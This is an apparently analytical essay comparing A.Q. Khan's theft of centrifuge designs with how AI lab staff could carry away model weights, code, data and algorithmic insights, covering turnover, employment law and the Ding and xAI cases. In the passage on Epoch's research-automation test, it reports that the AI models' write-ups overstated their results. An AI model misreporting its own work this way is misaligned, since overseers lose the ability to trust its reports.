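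Pakistan had little industry that could make centrifuge parts, so it had to buy them. Khan knew where Urenco's contractors bought theirs, and this may have been the most useful knowledge he brought home. Much of it was not formally secret, and an employee could remember which firms made good bearings without stealing any documents.

According to a US State Department cable, Dutch officials later told American diplomats that Pakistani buyers had asked in late 1976 and early 1977 for rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves and pumps, equipment for etching ball bearings, and one complete centrifuge for laboratory work. The buyers probably wanted the complete machine so they could take it apart and learn what the drawings left out.

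The best-documented purchase is of steel tubes. The Dutch government told parliament in 1980 that an unnamed company had exported 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel to Pakistan. That autumn a law student at Tilburg identified the company as Van Doorne Transmissie, a local firm that belonged to the former owners of the DAF car and truck works. *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, gives the student's count as 6,200 tubes, delivered in 1976. The order came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn, and the firm had no export licence. An Economic Affairs spokesman said Van Doorne had carried on despite spoken and written warnings. Its manager replied that the tubes were "very common" and that anyone could order them anywhere. The manager also said the firm learned it needed a licence only in September 1979, when customs at Schiphol airport sent back about 300 of the tubes.

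The manager was partly right. An official at Economic Affairs admitted to the embassy that steel tubing did not generally require a licence, and that the ministry expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one. The embassy called the tubes centrifuge casings, but the G-2's rotors needed a special hard steel, so the tubes may have been for rotors. If so, Pakistan was already buying for the German design in 1976, well before it could use the tubes.

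In 1978 Pakistan bought a batch of inverters from a British subsidiary of Emerson Electric, an American manufacturer. The British government tightened its export controls only after the sale became public. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role*, which draws on papers from 1978 and 1979, shows that American officials were following Khan's lead role in these "shopping expeditions" at the time.

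Some of Khan's supplies came through old friends. Henk Slebos, who had known Khan since their student days, visited FDO about the welding work and later became one of Khan's main suppliers. The Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory* estimates that perhaps a thousand firms profited from supplying Khan. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, concludes that espionage alone would not have given Pakistan a nuclear capability, and that Khan needed the procurement network to turn the designs into working machines.

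### Khan's customers

The network that bought for Pakistan later sold to other countries. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) dates Iran's first purchase to 1987, when Iran received centrifuge designs and sample machines. In the mid-1990s Iran bought P-1 centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted, and by 1996 it had drawings of the P-2 model. Libya bought 20 assembled P-1s in 1997 and parts for 200 more, then ordered 10,000 P-2s, each with about 100 different components. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a shipment of parts for Libya seized from the ship BBC China. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, and he confessed to selling to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

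Iraq turned Khan down in 1990, suspecting a trap. North Korea chose the P-2 centrifuge and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, according to Montgomery. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

Slebos was still shipping to Pakistan in 2001, when he sent 10,000 unfinished bottom bearings to an institute in Rawalpindi. Lewis notes that the bearings matched the CNOR centrifuge, which Pakistan had dropped some fifteen years earlier, so they were probably for resale. A Dutch court acquitted Slebos on that charge because the government had not told him in time that the export was prohibited.

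### Kemp's case against the decisive theft

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) gives good reason to doubt that Khan's theft made Pakistan's bomb possible, which is the first part of the usual account. The second part is that the theft then spread the centrifuge to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser at the US State Department, collected the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also analysed the centrifuge's technical requirements and used once-secret American and British government studies of the same question.

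Kemp concludes that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries did it with no outside help and several others could have. In a passage quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. The remaining barrier is the ability to manage a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq lacked.

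On one account, the stolen drawings slowed Pakistan down, contrary to the usual story. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed subcritical machines on their own took an average of two. Pakistan had been planning a simple subcritical machine itself, and when it switched to Khan's plans it had to redo the rest of its enrichment plans, which caused delays.

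I would not take the comparison at face value, and neither should anyone who reads the two numbers side by side.

The two-year average is for short machines, which are easier to build and have less enrichment capacity. It also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier disappeared gradually over the 1970s and 1980s, so his conclusion is better supported for a country starting today than for Pakistan in 1976.

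### How much time the theft saved

The closest thing to an estimate made without hindsight dates from 1960. Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, grouped countries by level of industry and estimated how long each group would need to enrich uranium for a weapon with centrifuges. Burr reports estimates of about 5 years for a country like Sweden, 6.5 for one like Brazil and 8 for one like Egypt, which would also need help from an industrial state. A secret study that later replaced this one, published by the National Security Archive (2022), also judged a small centrifuge plant feasible for the countries it covered that had no weapons programme.

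Pakistan in the 1970s belonged in the third group, or between the second and the third. The Washington Institute dates its centrifuge project to 1976, when Khan brought the plans, and most histories date its first weapons-grade uranium to the early 1980s, six or seven years later. Based on the 1960 figures, the theft and the purchases together saved a year or two at most. This estimate is rough because in 1960 Union Carbide knew of nobody who had run even two centrifuges connected together.

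Albright and Hinderstein see a larger effect. They argue that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance, and that even a few drawings and components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) also credits Khan with greatly advancing the programme of a country that had almost no industrial capability. Much of the disagreement with Kemp is about which machine Pakistan needed. Khan chose a machine with bellows and special steel, which depended on imports. A short aluminium machine would have depended on them much less but enriched uranium more slowly.

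The timing also helped Pakistan, because Khan's project was already two years old when American pressure ended the country's plans to produce plutonium in 1978. Without the theft, Pakistan would probably still have built a centrifuge, but a simpler one, and perhaps a few years later. Khan mainly gave it a better machine and a way to buy the parts, which meant more bombs in the long run. Pakistan went on to develop a P-3 and a P-4, still with maraging steel rotors, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007).

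Montgomery even counts the spread of Khan's centrifuges as a success for nonproliferation, because intelligence agencies could easily track customers who all bought the same parts. This is a fair description of Libya, but it is much harder to accept for Pakistan and North Korea, which both ended up with working enrichment plants.

### Gernot Zippe

The centrifuge design Khan copied had itself reached the West in the memory of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist. Soviet forces captured him in 1945 and put him to work on centrifuges with other German and Austrian prisoners, under the physicist Max Steenbeck. American scientists had tried centrifuges during the war and dropped them because they kept breaking down. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarises the three changes that solved the problem: the rotor stood on the tip of a needle, almost without friction; loose bearings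 let it settle around its own centre of mass; and electromagnetic fields drove it, as in an electric motor. None of these ideas was new, and Kemp, whose history Wellerstein describes, argues that the Americans could have had a working machine during the war.

The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take any notes. "I had it in my head," he recalled in an interview reprinted in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957 he realised how far behind the West was, and in 1958 he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge within about two years. The work was unclassified and his progress reports were public. He declined to become an American citizen and join the secret programme, and in 1960 he returned to Europe, where he worked for German industry. Urenco later adopted machines of his type.

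The Soviets had agreed to let Zippe go, and he stole nothing, but for the people trying to keep the centrifuge secret, the result was much the same as if he had. In 1960 the United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, partly because of what Zippe had shown in Virginia. The secrecy was about fifteen years old when Khan broke it, and it had begun after the basic design was in print. Iraq's engineers used one of Zippe's reports in the 1980s.

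### Designs without know-how, and the reverse

Several programmes started with different mixtures of paper and experience, and their progress can be compared, at least roughly.

| Programme | Designs on paper | Experienced people | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, from 1958 | None from the Soviet project | Zippe | About 2 years to rebuild the machine | Electricity Forum |
| Pakistan, from 1976 | Urenco drawings | Khan, for materials | 6 years to complete its centrifuge | Montgomery, citing Kemp |
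| Iraq, from 1987 | An old Urenco design | German engineers, after a poor start | 3.5 years to a first test | Wood and colleagues |
| Iran, from 1987 | Pakistani drawings, with sample parts | Few at first | 12 years to its first acknowledged test with uranium gas | Wood and colleagues |

The programmes' milestones and machines differ. Virginia also had a laboratory that had worked on centrifuges since the 1930s, and Iran was at war until 1988. Even so, the programme with the most documents and the fewest experienced people was by far the slowest. Khan later said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Iraq is the clearest case, because the same programme floundered at first and recovered once the Germans arrived.

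Know-how without designs worked better, but Zippe was an unusual case. He had been the lead experimenter on the whole machine for years, and it was small enough for one person to understand completely. A specialist in one component could not have done the same, and by the 1970s Urenco's centrifuges were long, complicated and the work of many specialists. Khan was a specialist of this kind, so he needed the drawings, and his background made them more useful to him than to a buyer without it.

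Carrigan found that states with successful weapons programmes almost never recruit foreigners for the important jobs. They send their own scientists to work or study in foreign laboratories and then bring them home. After the Cold War, Western governments worried that Russian weapons scientists would leave for Iran and paid them to stay, while Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Khan fits this pattern, except that no one has shown that Pakistan sent him to Urenco.

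## What AI staff could carry away

Khan needed drawings, whereas Zippe remembered the design of a whole centrifuge. An AI laboratory has four kinds of secrets, and an employee can take some kinds only by copying a file.

| Secret | How it leaves | What the recipient needs | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only as a copied file | Chips to run the model, and software that fits it | Newer models pass it within months, but it keeps its abilities |
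| Code and training data | As copied files, though people remember the main choices | Chips, and engineers who can adapt the code | Code within a year or so, good data more slowly |
| Algorithmic insights | In memory | Chips for experiments and for a large training run | Probably months |
| Know-how of large training runs | In people, best in a whole team | A cluster of similar size | Probably slowest |

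The last column is mostly guesswork, because no study seems to have measured directly how long any of these secrets lasts.

### Model weights

The largest models that companies let the public download have about a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model take up one terabyte. They fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and an office connection of one gigabit per second could send them in a little over two hours. Nobody could memorise them, since reciting the numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years, so an employee who wants the weights has to get access to the file.

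Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on securing AI models, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the laboratories does not require direct read access to the full model weights. Anyone who has unrestricted access can easily copy them.

A thief who has the weights needs very little else. A terabyte of weights just fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the program that runs the model is a far smaller file. Weights are a finished product, unlike Khan's drawings, which were instructions for building something. The nearest equivalent in Khan's case is the complete centrifuge that Pakistani buyers tried to order in the 1970s.

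Some of a model's abilities can also leak without an insider. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this.

Stolen weights fall behind quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 169.9, its successor Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. Someone who stole Fable 5 would have been 16.4 points behind by November.

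### Code and training data

A million lines of code take up about 40 megabytes, small enough to email. The code records a laboratory's methods exactly, including settings that nobody would remember. But it is written for that laboratory's own chips and internal tools, so a recipient has to adapt it.

Training data is the largest of the secrets. A token, the unit of text that models read, is about four characters long, so a hundred trillion tokens fill some 400 terabytes. But most of that text comes from the public web, where a rival can collect it too, so the secret is mainly how to choose and clean it.

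Training data may be worth a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of what a leading company's runs use, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. If the result holds at scale, much of what people call algorithmic progress is in datasets, and an employee would need to copy files to take all of it.

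The method for selecting training data is easier to carry away. One modern technique is to train a small program to predict which texts will improve a model, and anyone who has worked on it can describe it in a minute. Patel and Han also found that the gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, so a rival who obtained only one would still benefit, whereas half a centrifuge design would be much less useful.

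Laboratories now also keep large collections of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for good results. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心. An employee couldn't reproduce these from memory but could tell a new employer which kinds of task had helped.

### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight is an idea for getting more capability from the same computing power when training or running models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. Early in 2024, the fact that this worked was an extremely valuable secret whose core would have fitted on a postcard.

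Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as reported by 机器之心). Most Claude models released in 2026, some of them the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

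Anthropic has an interest here, since it has been asking legislators to lower the compute threshold in AI laws from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. But it also has the actual figures, which outsiders had overestimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so training a model of a given capability takes about a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier. A rival a year behind would therefore need about 6 × 10^26 operations to match a new model trained with 10^26. If a former employee taught the rival that year's methods, it would need about 10^26.

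If an Nvidia H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a three-month run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 of the chips, and one of 1.7 × 10^25 needs roughly 5,500. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from about $140 million to $24 million. The smaller sum is close to Kemp's estimate of the cost of a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year.

Sixfold is at the high end of the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives about threefold, which would leave the rival needing 3.3 × 10^25. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several others. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year. Another, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Across that range, the year's methods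 save the rival between a third and 85 percent of the compute.

The calculation also assumes that the rival learns all of the year's methods, but one employee usually knows a few of them well and has only heard of the rest.

Many insights also work only at scale. *Efficiency vs Capability* breaks down a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes that depend on scale and only about 2.6-fold from changes that help at any size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique saves 10 percent on a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A small group with a few hundred chips would therefore gain little from most stolen insights, while another leading company or a state with a large cluster would gain a great deal.

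A recipient with less compute does gain in another way, by learning which experiments to skip. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers who lack compute can't find out which of their ideas work. An employee who has seen many experiments fail can tell a new employer about them without taking any documents, and this would be very hard to prove afterwards.

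### Know-how, and a test of what an idea is worth

Patel and Han argue that research on model design has always mattered more for making very large runs possible than for saving compute. As runs grow, the signals that adjust the weights can explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes too slow to be practical. The fixes are partly codified knowledge, since papers and code describe many of them. Diagnosing a fault as it emerges in a run on a hundred thousand chips is closer to know-how, and a rival would probably get that skill by hiring several people from the same team.

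Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test that bears on the difference between having an idea and being able to use it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

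Sol and Fable 5 both mostly failed. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

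The results suggest that a good idea is worth stealing, but that even a full written account of it is not enough. Models that didn't know the answer made almost no progress with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, while Astra, which knew it, got further than any of them but still fell short. Iran's engineers similarly had the drawings and still lost their centrifuges. The evidence is thin, since Epoch tested only one method, and a rival laboratory would assign experienced people as well as AI models. Those models are also improving fast, and if they learn to turn a written method into a working one, know-how will protect a laboratory much less than it does now.

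### How long the secrets last

The best indirect evidence on whether one company has kept a decisive method to itself is how close together the leading companies are. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, a gap of about four months. If one company had kept such a method secret for two years, the gap should be wider. Still, the companies might each hold different secrets of similar value, and the comparison covers only released models.

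The idea behind o1 spread about that fast. OpenAI released the first version in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained them. If OpenAI's suspicion about distillation was right, DeepSeek moved that fast partly by copying o1's answers. Either way, the most valuable insight of 2024 was public about four months after the product that used it, though OpenAI had kept it secret for somewhat longer than that.

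*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of spread between two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month through knowledge that diffuses from the leader, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. Diffusion alone would halve the gap in six or seven months. Gan chose these values to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are informed assumptions, not measurements. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so it needs twelve months to catch up even if the leader stops completely. This result doesn't depend much on the exact values.

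AI secrets may be going out of date faster than in 2024. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If methods are improving at close to that rate, a departing employee's knowledge goes out of date sooner, but each month of it is worth more on the day they leave. The true change is probably smaller than sevenfold because, as 机器之心 notes, the general capabilities index has not sped up as much.

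The companies behave as if their secrets matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even a chart of loss figures can be sensitive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI published them anyway, for the sake of shared safety standards, and Anthropic followed within two weeks.

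Companies also publish less than they used to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes this to commercial interests and judges that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights. Publishing less should make secrets last longer, and it makes the people who know them more attractive to rivals.

### The comparison with Khan

An AI thief can get the necessary equipment more easily than Khan could. Pakistan had the drawings by 1976 and still needed six years, thousands of special steel tubes and a network of suppliers, some of whom customs officers and journalists noticed. Someone with stolen AI methods needs chips, which companies all over the world sell or rent out for ordinary uses. American export controls have made the best chips harder to get in some countries, above all China, but it is much harder to infer a buyer's purpose from an order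 for 5,500 chips than from one for 6,500 centrifuge tubes.

Kaplan's figures make this worse for anyone who hopes to police AI by watching large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the point about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement. Under the plan, laboratories would publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. That assumption is wrong if smaller clusters are enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was speaking of most of its models, and that the strongest ones may well have used more computation. He guesses that reproducing Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 operations.

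However, much AI knowledge is already public. Patel and Han's improvements, 44-fold in all if the two factors are multiplied, came entirely from public recipes and data. Epoch's test method was in a publicly available paper. Zippe's reports had also made the centrifuge partly public before Khan arrived, but Urenco's improvements stayed useful for decades. Pakistan was still building on the German design long after Khan had left, while an AI company that relied on methods from 2024 would be far behind today.

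How much this reassures the owners of a shared cluster depends on what they fear. If they mainly want to stay ahead, a leaked insight sets them back a few months, and they can recover by moving faster. If they fear a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, a model that has it is still dangerous after a better one comes out, just as the CNOR centrifuge still enriched uranium even though the design was old when Pakistan built it.

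## How often AI staff change employers and what the law allows

Staff who leave an AI laboratory take its training methods and know-how with them in their heads, so the laboratory can keep these secret only if its staff stay or those who leave don't pass them on. Khan worked for FDO for almost four years, which would be an ordinary length of stay at a leading AI company.

### How many people leave

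The most quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. According to its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11 percent of its staff a year, DeepMind 12 percent, OpenAI 18 percent and Meta 20 percent. Between 41 and 64 percent would remain after four years, depending on the company.

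SignalFire takes its figures from career profiles, which show a move only after someone updates the page, and it invests in companies that compete for the same staff. The figures also don't separate the few hundred people who know how a model was trained from everyone else. They are only a rough guide, but nobody seems to have published better ones for single companies.

Moves between AI companies are also lopsided. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. What these engineers know will tend to accumulate at the company they most want to join.

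The figures also predate the competition for AI staff in mid-2025. In June of that year Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new Meta laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which a Meta executive called an exaggeration. Two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta returned within about a month, and in January 2026 OpenAI rehired two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that former OpenAI staff had set up a year earlier.

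Companies also hire whole teams at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid Inflection roughly $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Such a deal transfers a team's know-how lawfully, with the old employer's consent.

There are no comparable figures for the 1970s. The surviving papers on the Khan affair concern one leaver and his acquaintances, and nobody seems to have counted how many centrifuge staff quit in a normal year. The biggest difference was probably that centrifuge staff had fewer places to take their knowledge than AI staff do today. A Dutch engineer who wanted to keep working on centrifuges could join the British or German partners, who already had the designs, or one of a few secret government programmes elsewhere. Most people who left would have ended up in jobs where a rotor drawing was useless. An engineer who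 leaves OpenAI can choose among several direct rivals in the same city, all of which will pay for what the engineer knows.

### Where researchers trained and where they work

If the worry is a rival state, moves between countries matter more than moves between companies. The standard source is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It sampled researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and recorded where they worked. It counted the country of their first degree as their country of origin. By that measure, 47 percent came from China and 18 percent from the United States. The United States employed 42 percent, down from 59 percent in 2019, and China employed 28 percent, up from 11 percent.

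At American institutions, 38 percent of researchers had first degrees from China and 37 percent had them from the United States. First degrees are only a rough guide to nationality, and conference papers have become a less reliable measure of skill as companies publish less. Still, a cluster that hired only citizens of its host country would turn away most of the people it wanted.

Few of those who move to the United States seem to go home. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American universities or companies in 2019, and found 87 still at such institutions. The other 13 include anyone who left, whatever their destination or reason, and nothing suggests that they took secrets.

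A rival state does not necessarily need researchers who have worked abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Pakistan in 1975 had nobody else with Khan's experience of Urenco's machines, whereas China already has a large AI workforce that returning researchers add to.

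### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, such clauses are void. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has also covered contracts signed in other states. The few exceptions mostly apply to people who sell a business.

Most other American states enforce non-compete clauses that a court finds reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck the ban down before it took effect. Michigan began enforcing the clauses in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was strongest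 for people with narrow technical specialities, which fairly describes people who train large models.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and is no broader than necessary. Employers in England also use garden leave, a notice period during which the employee stays at home on full pay. Because employees on garden leave are still employed, they still owe a duty of loyalty and cannot start a new job until the leave ends. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had put some of its London staff under paid restrictions lasting six months or a year.

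Gan models how knowledge spreads between rivals by assuming that about a tenth of the remaining gap closes every month. A rival that waits six months for a new hire on paid leave would then already have learned 47 percent of what the person could have taught it, and 72 percent after twelve months. Paid leave would have protected Urenco much less, because its designs stayed useful for decades.

In continental Europe, employers generally have to pay for a non-compete. French courts refuse to uphold one without compensation, and German law requires at least half of the former salary and limits the restriction to two years. The EFAI laboratory in Paris can therefore impose a non-compete if its budget covers the compensation, which DeepMind's American colleagues cannot do. In a cluster spread over several countries, staff doing the same work would be free to leave on quite different terms.

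### What an employee may keep in memory

American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses the information by improper means. The information can take any form, and in *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999) the supreme court of Washington state held that a memorised client list could be as much a trade secret as a copied one.

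The owner can't easily stop the person from taking the job. Under the same Act, a judge may restrict someone's new employment only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Some states favour the owner more and accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a person whose new job closely resembles the old one is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the litigator Sarah Tishler, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the judges reasoned that the theory would impose non-competes indirectly. In California the owner has to show that somebody acquired a secret improperly, disclosed it or used it, and possession alone is not enough.

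The law elsewhere also distinguishes trade secrets from an employee's own skill. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), about a sales manager who left a poultry firm and set up a rival, the English Court of Appeal held that former employees must keep trade secrets confidential but may use other confidential knowledge that has become part of their own experience. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive protects employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in their normal work.

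So an employee breaks the law by reciting a memorised formula to a rival, but not by using a learned sense of which training runs will fail. Most algorithmic insights fall between these two cases. The fact that reinforcement learning works at scale was a secret in early 2024 and general professional knowledge a year later, and a researcher who changed jobs in between could hardly have avoided taking it to the new employer.

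Urenco's designs were also state secrets, and a duty to keep a state secret covers whatever the person remembers. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about enrichment secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. AI methods have no such status, so a state would have to classify what the staff of a shared cluster remember before it could protect it this way.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

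Only one of the recent AI cases has gone through a full criminal trial. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single computer. This is written knowledge about how to build and run a cluster. Prosecutors did not mention any model weights.

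During this time Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese start-up and was founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied for a Chinese government talent programme. Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that he had pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs. They also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an office door while Ding was in China. Less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, he downloaded everything to his own computer.

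A jury took three hours in January 2026 to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft was well proved, though Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

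On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing and that the State Department had sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned entities at five.

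The sentence is about a quarter of the one the Amsterdam court gave Khan, though Khan never served his. In both cases, the evidence of a link to a foreign government was weak. The Dutch working group could not establish that Khan had passed data to a foreign power, and Chhabria found that the thief had courted the Chinese state but saw no proof that he meant to serve it. Prosecutors need that proof for the more serious charge, but the partners in a shared cluster would want to know about the loss long before anyone had such proof.

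There is little evidence of how much the documents helped anyone. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Google itself detected and reported the copying. But its security staff caught Ding many months after his first upload, and anyone who had received a copy in 2022 could have used it for over a year.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

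Elon Musk's AI company xAI hired Xuechen Li in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. According to xAI's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, he had access to every part of its technology. The company alleges that he uploaded its files to his personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud (*Complaint*, 2025).

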